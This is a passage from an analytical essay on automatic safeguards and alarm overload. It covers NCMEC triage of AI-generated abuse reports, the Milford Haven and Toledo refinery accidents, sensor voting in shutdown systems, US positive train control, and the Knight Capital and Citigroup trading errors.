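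The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that searches for child abuse images online, found more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (IWF, 2026). In Georgia, an investigation by Senator Jon Ossoff found that reports of AI-generated child abuse material had increased by more than 3,000% (95.5 WSB, *AI-generated child sex abuse reports surge in Georgia*, 2026), though an increase that large usually means the starting number was small.

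AI-generated images may disrupt triage out of proportion to their number. NCMEC's software recognises files it has seen before, so staff can concentrate on new ones, which are more likely to show a child who is still being abused. In 2025, 48% of the images that companies sent were unique. AI-generated images are usually new too, so they add to the files that most need human review, and police may spend days looking for a child who does not exist. Police cannot safely ignore these images, because offenders also use AI to alter photographs of real children. NCMEC has counted more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated material since 2023.

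## Alarms and automatic shutdown in process plants

A refinery's control-room staff may have only minutes to find the alarm that matters, whereas a police task force can put a weak report aside for a month. On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires hit the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales after a lightning strike disrupted the plant. One control valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, according to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Liquid could not leave one vessel and built up inside it.

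The operators had many alarms but little help interpreting them. A high-level alarm shows that a vessel is filling but not why. To find out, an operator has to compare the flow in with the flow out. HSE found that the control-room screens gave no overview of these flows, and that the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also criticised attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

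### Twelve hours of alarms at Toledo

A similar accident 28 years later left a minute-by-minute record. On 20 September 2022, a fire at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two brothers who worked there, Ben and Max Morrissey, and caused about $597 million in damage. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates such accidents but cannot punish anyone, describes the accident in *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024).

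A leak that morning had forced one unit to shut down, and the disturbance spread to others. At 5:41 p.m., a board operator, who runs the plant from the control room, opened a valve to relieve an overfull vessel. This sent naphtha, a flammable liquid similar to petrol, into a tower that was handling only vapour at the time. The tower filled in about 14 minutes, and naphtha overflowed through a side pipe into a drum that normally held fuel gas for the refinery's furnaces.

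The drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10, and the board operator radioed colleagues outside to check the drum at 6:17. From 6:10 through 6:17, the control desk received 55 alarms, about one every nine seconds. The outside operators began draining the drum, but naphtha was entering at more than 18,700 barrels a day and the closed drain could carry only about 9,800. The brothers released naphtha onto the ground, and the vapour caught fire at 6:46. The valve feeding the overflow stayed open until 7:04.

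The desk had received 3,712 alarms in twelve hours. The most frequent alarm in the last 75 minutes was for high flow into the drum from the unit that contained the overflowing tower, which pointed towards the source. The CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. It concluded that with fewer alarms, the operators might have recognised the source and closed the valve. That is plausible but uncertain, because the refinery had no written procedure for liquid in the drum, and operators usually dealt with high levels by asking someone to drain the liquid.

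### Why alarms multiply

In older control rooms, an alarm needed its own wiring and a light on a crowded panel, so somebody had to justify the expense and space. In a computerised control room, an engineer can add one by setting a limit on a measurement the system already collects. Stanton et al., in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, note that people at first saw computer-based alarm systems as a panacea. The operator still has to read each alarm, and the engineer's budget does not include the time this takes. Investigators at the oil company Esso once counted 8,500 alarms in a single 12-hour shift, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*.

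Concern for safety can make this worse. Process Engineering's *Managing alarms to eliminate overload* (2002) argues that the safety culture that followed the 1974 Flixborough disaster, an explosion at an English chemical works, contributed to the overload at Milford Haven. Engineers may take the blame for an accident if they leave out an alarm, but they are rarely criticized for adding an unnecessary one. Platforms that send too many reports to the CyberTipline face much the same incentive.

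The main guides are now meant to make engineers justify each alarm again. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) takes its definition from them, under which an alarm must indicate a problem that the operator has to act on. Under ISA 18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, an alarm that only prompts the operator to pass on information may belong in another system. EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial plant owners, sets a target of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. According to the guide, more than 100 in ten minutes is "very likely to lead to the operator abandoning use of the system", and Toledo's desk reached 281 that evening.

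ISA 18.2 also recommends that a plant spend less than about 1% of its time in an alarm flood, usually defined as more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The CSB objects to the measurement period, which is at least 30 days. One percent of a month is about seven hours, so a plant could meet the target even if one operator spent nearly a whole shift overwhelmed. Toledo met the standard's targets in most months of 2022. Low averages are not evidence that operators can cope with an emergency, when they need alarms most.

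Better settings would have prevented some of the alarms. With a "deadband", for example, an alarm that sounds at 80% full might not reset until the level falls below 75%, so a level hovering around 80% sets it off only once. In Toledo's last 75 minutes, 203 different alarms sounded a total of 765 times, and six of them accounted for 47% of that total. The CSB is right that deadbands and time delays would have made the flood more manageable, but even if each of those six had sounded only once, the operators would still have received about 410 alarms, or 55 every ten minutes.

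Operators can also "shelve" an alarm, which hides it for a set period. This is sensible when somebody is already dealing with the alarm. As the tower filled, a board operator shelved its two high-level alarms, which removed a reminder that the tower was about to overflow.

The refinery's new owner has since adopted EEMUA's guidance for upsets and reviews alarm floods daily as well as monthly, and the CSB has closed its recommendation on the subject. But having fewer alarms does not guarantee a correct diagnosis. In 2014, a toxic gas release at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, killed four workers. Perez cites the investigators' finding that staff had noticed high-pressure alarms but attributed them to a familiar problem with condensed water. People at Target had also found a harmless explanation for a correct warning.

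### Shutdown without a human decision

A safety instrumented system shuts down a process without waiting for an operator. Its sensors measure a condition such as pressure or liquid level. When a reading crosses a set limit, the logic unit closes valves or takes other steps to bring the plant to a defined safe state. IEC 61511, an international standard, covers the design, operation and maintenance of these systems.

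Engineers usually keep the safety system separate from the control system, so that one fault is less likely to disable both. The control system can be faulty, as at Milford Haven, where it showed the wrong position for a valve. Engineers also usually set the safety system to fail safe, so that a lost signal or power cut drives the plant towards shutdown. This means that a broken wire can stop production. Perez notes that failing safe is common practice rather than a requirement of the standard.

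Many plants still rely on people for part of this protection. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* covers such arrangements and lists the British edition of IEC 61511 as good practice. BP, which ran the Toledo refinery, counted an operator's response to an alarm as protection against overfilling only if the operator would have enough time to act. At Toledo, the liquid reached the top of the drum's measuring range about five minutes after the first alarm, during a flood of alarms that had lasted all day.

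Toledo's automatic shutdown systems protected the furnaces downstream and could act only after liquid had entered the fuel pipes. No automatic system stopped naphtha from flowing into the tower when it was full.

### Why an abrupt stop can be dangerous

Cutting the power to a whole plant may cause the accident that the operators are trying to prevent. If a reactor is running a reaction that gives off heat, the power cut stops the cooling pumps but not the reaction, and the temperature and pressure can rise until the vessel leaks or bursts. A safer sequence is to stop the feed, keep the cooling on until the reaction dies down, and then release the remaining pressure to a safe place.

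In the United States, when a federal court halts a workplace operation because of imminent danger, its order must allow people to stop the work "in a safe and orderly manner". Federal rules also assign emergency shutdowns to qualified operators, because they know the sequence.

Units in a process plant are connected, so stopping one can endanger another. On the morning of the Toledo accident, staff shut down a unit that treated naphtha, though too late to prevent the leak. The crude oil tower upstream kept producing naphtha, which the shutdown procedure sent to storage. The procedure did not cover the possibility that storage might be unable to take the full flow if the tower was also unstable. Several of the day's later problems followed from this.

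According to the CSB, the refinery should have shut down the crude tower as well or put it into "hot circulation", in which hot liquid keeps moving around the unit while normal production stops. Hot circulation resembles the reversible pause in the first section's example. Not every process allows it, but those that do give operators an option between normal production and a full shutdown.

### How many sensors should agree

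A shutdown system has to avoid both missing a real emergency and tripping when there isn't one, since a spurious trip costs money and may be dangerous. Suppose that in a given period each sensor has a 0.01 probability of failing to respond to a real emergency and a 0.05 probability of signalling a false one. Suppose also that sensors fail independently and that a false signal lasts until the end of the period.

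If either of two sensors can stop the plant, both must fail for the system to miss an emergency, which has a probability of 0.01², or 0.0001. But a false signal from either one will now stop the plant, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.95², or 0.0975. A third sensor allows a vote, in which two must agree before the plant shuts down. The system then misses an emergency only if at least two of the three fail:

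3(0.01)²(0.99) + (0.01)³ ≈ 0.0003.

The same calculation with 0.05 gives the probability of a spurious trip.

| Sensors that must signal danger | Misses a real emergency | Trips spuriously |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Either of two | 0.0001 | 0.0975 |
| Both of two | 0.0199 | 0.0025 |
| Any two of three | 0.0003 | 0.007 |

Compared with a single sensor, two-out-of-three voting reduces missed emergencies by a factor of more than 30 and spurious trips by a factor of about seven. Reducing both is unusual, because changing the threshold on a single detector normally reduces one type of error but increases the other. Voting requires extra equipment and maintenance.

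Letting either of two sensors stop the plant misses even fewer emergencies than two-out-of-three voting, but the improvement is rarely worth the extra spurious trips. Suppose an emergency occurs in one period out of ten and a spurious trip costs $1 million. Switching from two-out-of-three voting to either-of-two would prevent about 0.00002 missed emergencies per period and cause about 0.09 more spurious trips. A missed emergency would have to cost about $4.6 billion to justify the change, several times the damage at Toledo. The change would be worthwhile if spurious trips were cheap enough.

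These figures depend heavily on the sensors failing independently. Suppose a tenth of the failures to respond have a common cause that disables every sensor at once, such as a blocked shared pipe or a calibration error. The chance of a missed emergency then rises from 0.0003 to about 0.0012 with two-out-of-three voting. With either-of-two, it rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0011, so most of that arrangement's advantage disappears. Adding more identical sensors cannot bring the chance below 0.001.

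Toledo's drum shows how this can happen. One of its level instruments calculated the depth of the liquid from its pressure, using a method that was correct only for a mixture of water and chemicals called amines. Naphtha is much lighter, so the reading levelled off at about 67% when the instrument's measuring range was full, and it never reached the highest alarm. Three of these instruments would have given the same wrong reading. A second instrument, which used radar, measured the level correctly. The refinery has since added an alarm that sounds when the two readings differ by more than 10 percentage points, because a large difference probably means that naphtha or a similar liquid is in the drum.

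An attacker can also be a common cause. In 2017, investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers built it to reprogram the safety controllers, according to Perez, and it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Adding sensors doesn't help if an intruder can change how the controllers respond to their signals.

### Missing and disabled trips

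Plants sometimes bypass a shutdown system, for instance to test a sensor without stopping production. With one of three sensors out of service, engineers have to decide whether a danger signal from one of the remaining two is enough to trigger a shutdown or whether both must signal. Requiring both keeps spurious trips rare, but raises the chance of missing an emergency to about 2%, worse than with a single sensor. Leaving the bypass in place after the test would make that risk permanent. Frequent spurious trips give staff a strong reason to leave it in place, much as false alarms gave FireEye's customers a reason to turn off automatic deletion.

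The tower at Toledo had no interlock, or automatic response to a reading outside its limits, to close the naphtha valve when the tower was too full. The CSB believes that a design team may have deleted this interlock in 2016, before the equipment was running. Someone commented in the project's records that automatic closure was "good design" but that only a pressure relief valve was needed. A relief valve could protect the tower from excessive pressure, but it could not stop liquid from leaving through the side pipe, a danger the team had not considered.

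The refinery later had a clear reason to reconsider in November 2019, when naphtha overflowed along the same route into the same drum. Operators closed the valve before the naphtha reached the furnaces, and the refinery investigated but added no automatic protection. The operators' success may have made relying on them seem safer than it was. Accident reports cannot show how common such omissions are, because no one investigates a plant that runs for decades without an interlock and never has an accident.

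### Permission to stop work

Employees can be a final safeguard if they are allowed to stop dangerous work. The US Supreme Court recognised in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980) that workers may refuse a task they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them, but refusing a task does not shut down a plant. Toledo's rules went further by giving all employees the right and responsibility to stop unsafe work, and some operating procedures gave qualified operators full authority to shut down their unit.

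On the morning of the accident, an outside operator warned over the radio that a pipe was taking a beating. "Somebody needs to make a call out here ASAP," he said, about 25 minutes before part of it broke. Nobody appears to have formally invoked the authority to stop work. That evening, a board operator considered the situation a "normal upset" and thought the team could handle it. The night coordinator ordered the refinery to shut down once liquid had reached the furnaces, calling it "a very easy decision", but by then it was too late.

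Some staff told investigators that they felt free to stop work, and several had done so before, so fear of punishment is not an obvious explanation. But Toledo's procedures did not specify which conditions should lead operators to shut down the crude tower or put it into circulation, so each person had to decide that an upset had become an emergency and then contradict colleagues who were still trying to fix it. For this reason, the CSB calls stop-work authority a "last resort" and wants companies to install automatic protection as well. Under a new procedure, Toledo's operators must shut down the tower if excessive pressure persists, which should make that decision easier.

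### Why this industry automated

Automatic shutdown suits process plants partly because the physics is well understood. Engineers know how much liquid a vessel holds and what pressure it can withstand, so they can set a limit years before anyone needs it. Most refinery hazards, such as a rising liquid level, also do not adapt to the plant's defences, whereas scammers rewrite advertisements to get past Meta's filter. The Triton attack is an exception.

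The harm is also harder for the company to ignore, because a fire destroys its equipment and may kill its employees. The company therefore suffers much more from its inaction than Meta does when a user loses money to a scam. People outside the plant may also be harmed, which is one reason governments did not leave safety to the companies.

Governments usually acted after disasters. The European Union's rules on major industrial hazards began after a toxic release at Seveso, Italy, in 1976, and legislators strengthened them after accidents at Bhopal and Toulouse. The rules now require companies to identify their safety systems, maintain them and show that they are adequate. European authorities must close a plant whose safety measures are seriously deficient, whereas an American workplace inspector cannot close one without a court order, which the Secretary of Labor has to request.

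The accident at Toledo suggests that without specific rules, a refinery may lack automatic protection even when its owners have a great deal to lose and the hazard is as simple as a full tower overflowing. The Toledo refinery had automatic protection at its furnaces, where American Petroleum Institute guidance recommended it, but none against overfilling the drum, for which the institute had no equivalent guidance. One accident cannot prove that the missing guidance was the reason, especially since BP's own guidance already listed automatic shutdown among the acceptable protections against overfilling.

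The CSB has asked the institute to fill the gap. The refinery has meanwhile limited how far the naphtha valve can open, which cuts the maximum flow from about 30,000 barrels a day to 10,000. It has also fitted the drum with an automatic drain, which operators can bypass.

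## Automatic train braking in the United States

Positive train control (PTC) brakes a train automatically when the crew fails to. It is meant to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, and trains entering work zones or running through a switch left in the wrong position. A refinery's owner can install an automatic shutdown on its own, but American railroads run trains over one another's track, so one company's locomotives have to work with another's signals. In 1970, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, first asked the rail regulator to study whether to require such a system. In December 2020, railroads finished installing PTC on the lines where the law requires it.

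### From Darien to Chatsworth

In 1893, Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that the driver could control a train's speed, according to Perez. From the early 1920s, federal regulators ordered many railroads to install equipment that could warn a crew or stop a train. The equipment was expensive to maintain, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2010), and regulators let railroads remove much of it as passenger traffic declined after the Second World War.

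On 20 August 1969, two commuter trains collided head-on near Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The accident prompted the NTSB's first request for automatic train braking. In 1987, after another collision injured 153 people, the NTSB recommended a mandatory standard, and in 1990 it put automatic braking on its first list of "most wanted" safety improvements.

Railroads tested computerised versions in the 1980s with some success but did not deploy them widely, mainly because of cost. The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates rail safety, told Congress in 1994 that the safety benefits could not justify an immediate mandate, and it reached the same conclusion in 2004. The agency spent about $40 million on prototypes and wrote rules to encourage voluntary adoption. Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, had a version working between New Haven and Boston by 2002, under a federal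 order tied to its new high-speed trains. The freight railroads planned to adopt the technology very slowly.

In January 2005, a freight train in Graniteville, South Carolina, ran through a switch left in the wrong position and hit a parked train. About 60 tons of chlorine gas escaped, and nine people died. On 12 September 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The president signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act 34 days later. It gave railroads until the end of 2015 to install positive train control (PTC) on main lines that carried passengers or the most toxic chemicals.

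Chatsworth was only one cause of the mandate. The bill had been before Congress since May 2007, and both houses had passed versions of it before the collision. But several senators cited Chatsworth in the final debate, and the regulator had accepted slow deployment until then. The disaster probably made the bill much harder to oppose, while the NTSB's recommendations and the existing prototypes gave Congress something specific to require.

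### How the system stops a train

GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2013), a report by Congress's audit office, describes the version the large freight railroads chose. Before departure, the railroad's central office sends the locomotive's computer a database of the track, the speed limits and the train's movement authority (permission to travel as far as a certain point). The computer tracks the train's position by GPS, and trackside radio units report signals and switch positions. Amtrak's system in the Northeast uses transponders in the track instead of GPS.

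The computer continuously calculates a braking curve, the highest speed at each point from which the train could still stop or slow down in time. If the train's speed gets too close to the curve, the computer warns the driver. If the driver does not slow down enough, the computer applies the brakes. The railroad has already authorized the computer to brake under set conditions, so nobody has to decide during the emergency whether to stop.

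The computer cannot predict exactly how far a particular freight train will travel before it stops. The distance depends on the weight of the cars, the condition of their brakes and how quickly the braking signal travels along the train. Designers therefore program the computer to aim for a point short of the real limit. An early project required a probability of 0.999995 that a train would stop before its limit, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Development of an Adaptive Predictive Braking Enforcement Algorithm* (2009). In one example, a freight train braking from 60 miles an hour needed a margin of 1,750 feet. With such margins, the computer often warned crews and started braking long before a competent driver would have. These needless stops are similar to spurious trips at a refinery, and they reduce the number of trains a line can carry.

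Brosseau, Moore Ede and colleagues (2013), in *Development of an Operationally Efficient PTC Braking Enforcement Algorithm for Freight Trains*, concluded that stopping 99.5% of trains before the limit would be safe enough. That allows one overrun in 200 automatic stops instead of one in 200,000, but the computer brakes only after the crew has failed to. If crews missed a hypothetical one stop signal in 100,000, a train would overrun about once in 20 million signals.

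Accepting more overruns shrinks the margin less than one might expect. If braking errors follow a bell curve and 1,750 feet gives the original certainty, a certainty of 99.5% still requires a margin of about 1,020 feet. The researchers therefore also improved the prediction. Their software measured how each train's brakes performed and applied the emergency brake if the first application was proving too weak. They tested it in simulations, along with software from Wabtec, the freight railroads' supplier.

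| Software | Stopped before the limit | Stopped much too early |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | – | 75.1% |
| Researchers' version | 98.9% | 8.2% |
| Wabtec, with braking data from the central office | 99.0% | 32.3% |
| Wabtec, without that data | 99.7% | 40.3% |

"Much too early" means stopping more than 500 feet short at speeds below 30 miles an hour, or more than 1,200 feet short at higher speeds. Of the three newer versions, only the Wabtec version without the extra data met the 99.5% target, and it stopped trains much too early about five times as often as the researchers' version. All three were still in development, but the results show the extent to which accuracy can reduce needless stops without a large loss of safety.

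### Costs twenty times the benefits

The regulator estimated that PTC would cost $13.2 billion over 20 years and produce $674 million in safety benefits, a ratio of about 20 to 1. GAO agreed that the costs probably exceeded the benefits but had little confidence in the exact figures, partly because some of the data were ten years old. The cost estimate does not look inflated, since by 2015 industry associations expected freight railroads to spend more than $9 billion on installation and commuter railroads more than $3.5 billion.

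The benefits are less certain. The Mercatus Center's *Positive Train Control* notes that the estimates appear to be projections from past accidents judged preventable, not measurements of PTC in use. A study for the Chlorine Institute, a trade group, argued that the regulator "vastly understates" the benefits, according to Progressive Railroading (2010). The institute feared that railroads would pass the cost on to companies that ship chlorine, so it had an interest in showing that the railroads themselves would gain a lot. The regulator had left out possible savings from better scheduling and lower fuel use, but railroads were already getting much of this from other technology. One railroad expected PTC to add only 1–2% to its fuel savings.

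PTC also cannot prevent most railway deaths, because about 95% of them result from collisions at road crossings and people trespassing on the track. Other train accidents killed about ten people a year from 2003 to 2012. Even if PTC had prevented all of those deaths for 20 years, it would have cost about $66 million per life saved, before accounting for the injuries and damage avoided.

A better argument for the mandate is that an average of past accidents leaves out worse ones that have not happened yet. If Graniteville's chlorine had escaped in a large city, it might have killed far more people. But for the benefits to match the costs, PTC would have to prevent about $840 million more harm each year than the regulator assumed, which is more than the damage from the Toledo refinery fire.

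The railroads' reluctance to install positive train control (PTC) differs from Meta's tolerance of scam ads because the regulator tried to count everyone's losses, not just the companies', and still found that PTC cost too much. A railroad that declined to install PTC before 2008 was therefore not simply ignoring harm to other people, although Congress was entitled to give more weight to preventing disasters, especially those that kill passengers who cannot protect themselves.

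### The missed deadline

By the end of 2012, railroads had fully equipped fewer than 1% of the locomotives that needed upgrades. They had to develop and combine more than 20 major components, many of which did not exist when Congress passed the law, and install about 38,000 radio units beside the track.

Some obstacles were outside the railroads' control. Commuter railroads struggled to obtain radio spectrum in big cities, where many other users wanted it, while seven freight railroads jointly owned a company that held licences for the right frequencies. In 2013, the communications regulator asked railroads to stop building some radio towers while it worked out how to handle environmental reviews and consultation with Native American tribes. The rail regulator had 11 staff to review every railroad's safety plan, and a plan could exceed 5,000 pages.

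Making the railroads' systems compatible was also difficult. One large freight railroad had to determine which of the 260 railroads that used its track needed PTC, according to GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015). Twenty of the 29 railroads GAO interviewed expected to finish one to five years late.

Railroads had a good reason to want more time for testing. One small railroad found thousands of defects in its system, and others had to suspend trials because of two safety-critical faults in the onboard software. Installing faulty software everywhere to meet a deadline could have stranded trains across the country and possibly given crews false confidence in a system that did not work. The regulator asked Congress for the power to extend deadlines case by case, and GAO supported the request.

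The railroads could arguably have started much earlier. Many components were missing in 2008 because the industry had not paid to develop them, although the NTSB had been asking for automatic braking for almost 40 years. BNSF began work on its system in 2003, and in 2013 it was the only one of the four largest freight railroads that still expected to finish on time. By 2015 it no longer expected to. Metrolink, the commuter railroad involved in the Chatsworth crash, had promised to be the first with a full system, and in 2015 it still expected to meet the deadline.

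People also died during the wait for PTC. The NTSB investigated 154 accidents between 1969 and 2019 that it believed PTC would have prevented, according to NTSB (2021). METRO Magazine reported that the accidents killed nearly 300 people and injured about 6,700. In May 2015, an Amtrak train derailed at excessive speed in Philadelphia, killing eight people, on track where PTC was not yet working. The deadline was still seven months away, so this crash is evidence of harm from the slow pace, not from the later extensions.

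In its count, the NTSB assumes that PTC would have been installed on the line and working on the day, so the count is a generous estimate of what an earlier mandate would have achieved. But working PTC would almost certainly have prevented some of the accidents. In 2003, for example, a Chicago-area commuter train entered a 10-mile-an-hour zone at 68 miles an hour and derailed, injuring 47 people.

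On balance, money explains most of the delay before 2008, and engineering explains most of it afterward. Congress gave railroads seven years to install the braking system, but they had to invent it first. Federal agencies could comply with an order to block forged email in about a year because the equipment already existed.

The deadline was also hard to enforce. In September 2015, METRO Magazine reported railroads' warnings that they would probably have to shut down major routes without an extension. Shutdowns would have hurt passengers and shippers as well as the companies. The following month, Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that had made enough progress. On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the regulator announced that the work was complete. It took five years longer than planned, but the mandate got it done after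 decades of recommendations, prototypes and encouragement had not.

### Failures and results since 2020

PTC now covers nearly 59,000 route miles, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2024). For freight railroads, that is just over 40% of the national network (Rush and Moscoso, *Rail Safety and Opportunities for Progress*, 2026).

In 2023, positive train control (PTC) failed to start on about 236 passenger trains and 894 freight trains, or roughly three a day. Railroads also voluntarily reported eight outages that each affected several trains. On 5 December 2025, two Florida railroads, Brightline and Florida East Coast, temporarily lost PTC when their central servers failed, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation.

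A train whose PTC fails to start generally may not leave, which is safe but can strand passengers and freight. If the system fails during a journey, the train may continue at a lower speed. Where ordinary signals are in place, the limits under federal regulations (eCFR) are 59 miles an hour for passenger trains and 49 for most freight trains. This is a sensible compromise between failing open and failing closed, because the train keeps moving and its lower speed makes a crew error less dangerous.

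In 2024 the regulator proposed a similar compromise for outages that prevent several trains from starting PTC. Trains could run under the lower speed limits for 24 hours. After that, they could run only at "restricted speed", which is slow enough for the crew to stop short of anything on the track. Rail unions worried that this flexibility would delay repairs. The restricted-speed requirement partly addresses their concern, since few railroads could tolerate running that slowly for long.

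Needless stops remain a problem for some types of PTC. In simulations of one type used on some passenger lines, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) found no overruns but a very high probability that trains would stop much too early. Simulations cannot show how often this happens in daily service, where an experienced driver may learn to brake early enough to avoid triggering the system.

The number of accidents prevented is harder to establish. When PTC stops a train before a red signal, the driver might have braked a moment later without it, or the track ahead might have been clear. Rush and Moscoso, who work for the freight railroads' association, report that the train accident rate has fallen by 31% since 2005, but PTC was incomplete for most of that time and cannot explain the whole decline. FreightWaves' *NTSB urges rail industry to take positive train control to the next* reported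 that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy called PTC "a safety win" while urging further improvements.

PTC was not meant to catch mechanical failures, so it could not have prevented the 2023 derailment of a Norfolk Southern train carrying hazardous materials in eastern Ohio, which investigators linked to an overheated wheel bearing. Crews must also judge for themselves how slowly to go at restricted speed. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Advisory 2026-01; Restricted Speed* (2026) describes seven recent accidents in which trains broke the restricted-speed rule, and it emphasizes trains running in PTC's "restricted mode". The agency responded by reminding railroads and their employees to follow the rule.

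## Runaway trading at Knight Capital and Citigroup

American railroads went without automatic braking for decades, mostly because no law required it. Knight Capital, a US brokerage involved in about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, already had a legal duty to control its software. In November 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5. It requires brokers to have controls designed to prevent mistaken orders from reaching the market. On 1 August 2012, more than a year after brokers had to comply, Knight's software sent millions of unwanted orders in 45 minutes, which cost the firm more than $460 million.

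### Old code on the eighth server

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs that morning. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. The router's servers still held Power Peg, a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded so that it would stop when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function elsewhere in the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

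In July 2012, Knight prepared the router for a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) programme for small investors' orders, due to open on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July, Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. CrowdStrike later adopted staged rollouts to catch faulty updates, but Knight's gave it little protection because the exchange's programme had not yet opened.

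At 8:01 that morning, an internal system began sending emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they came in. Reading them was apparently nobody's job, so this differed from the alert fatigue suspected at Target. Anyone who had understood the emails would have had up to an hour and a half to correct the server before trading began.

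When the market opened, seven servers worked properly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which had no working count of the shares it had traded and kept trading on customer orders it had already filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router. The router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened. Their monitoring tool reported trades only after they had happened, did not display the firm's limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The positions were also in an account that held trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where they came from.

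Knight's technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then started running Power Peg as well. Undoing the latest change was a sensible first guess because the software had failed on its first day, but disconnecting the router would have stopped the trading whatever the cause. Knight had no procedure for when staff should disconnect a faulty system, so it lacked what Perez calls a trigger.

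### The control that Knight lacked

Knight had controls against mistaken orders at several points, but nearly all came before the router. The SEC found no adequate control at the last point before orders reached the market. A simple comparison of the orders entering the router with those leaving it would have exposed the fault. The router had a price limit, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had.

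Rule 15c3-5 also requires a limit on the firm's total exposure that automatically prevents further orders. Knight had no such limit. The account that was collecting the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the trading. By the end, Knight owned $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back. If these positions grew steadily, by about $150 million a minute, they passed $2 million in roughly one second, and even an automatic limit of $100 million would have stopped the router in less than a minute.

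Neither weak incentives nor difficult engineering explains this gap well. Knight bore the trading loss itself, and the $12 million penalty, the first under the rule according to the SEC (2013), was less than 3% of that loss. One of Knight's trading groups also already had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies.

A better explanation is that nobody at Knight had asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned. To comply with the rule, the firm listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, which could not reveal a missing one. Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. It corrected that system but did not review its general defences against mistaken orders. The designers at Toledo made a similar mistake when they protected a tower against excess pressure but not against overflowing.

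### 711 warnings at Citigroup

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London-based brokerage meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the order screen's box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for the value of the sale. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the entry created orders to sell $444 billion of shares.

A broken data feed then hid the mistake. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority explains that the software could not get the index price and used −1 instead. The box the trader checked therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked right for a $58 million sale, though other boxes on the screen showed the true value.

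At 8:56, a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Of the 711, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the firm's supervisor. The trader dismissed the other 646, which were soft blocks, all at once without reading them. A final box showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

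| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Stopped by soft warnings | 0 | $0 |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended automatically after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

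Automatic limits that did not need the trader's agreement stopped $411 billion, or 93% of the basket. Citigroup's trading software also spread the sales over the day, which is the main reason so little had been sold when the trader cancelled the rest at 9:10. Even so, an index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The people assigned to watch for such errors did not catch this one. The usual monitoring team was on leave, and the desk covering for it received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but did not escalate them. When the market fell, that desk phoned colleagues and read newswires to find out why. A second team, whose software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, emailed its warning 20 minutes after the trader cancelled. The trader found the mistake alone, after noticing an unexpected position on another screen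 at 9:07. Cancelling then took several attempts.

### Where to put a hard block

A hard block on the basket's total value would have rejected the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, but its London desk had none. The firm extended the block to London 11 days after the error, so technical difficulty cannot explain the nine-year delay. The PRA had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

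Soft warnings are still useful. Citigroup's software issued one for any single order above $50 million, and blocking every such order would have obstructed legitimate business. But a trader who has just made a mistake is in a poor position to judge a warning about it, especially when another part of the screen seems to confirm the intended figure.

A hard block should therefore be set well above normal trading, at a level where an order is very likely to be a mistake. New York's limit was $4 billion, almost 70 times the sale the trader intended and less than 1% of the sale actually entered. London's hard limit of $2 billion per stock was too loose, because a basket of 349 stocks could pass it and still be worth hundreds of billions. Citigroup cut that limit to $250 million three days after the error.

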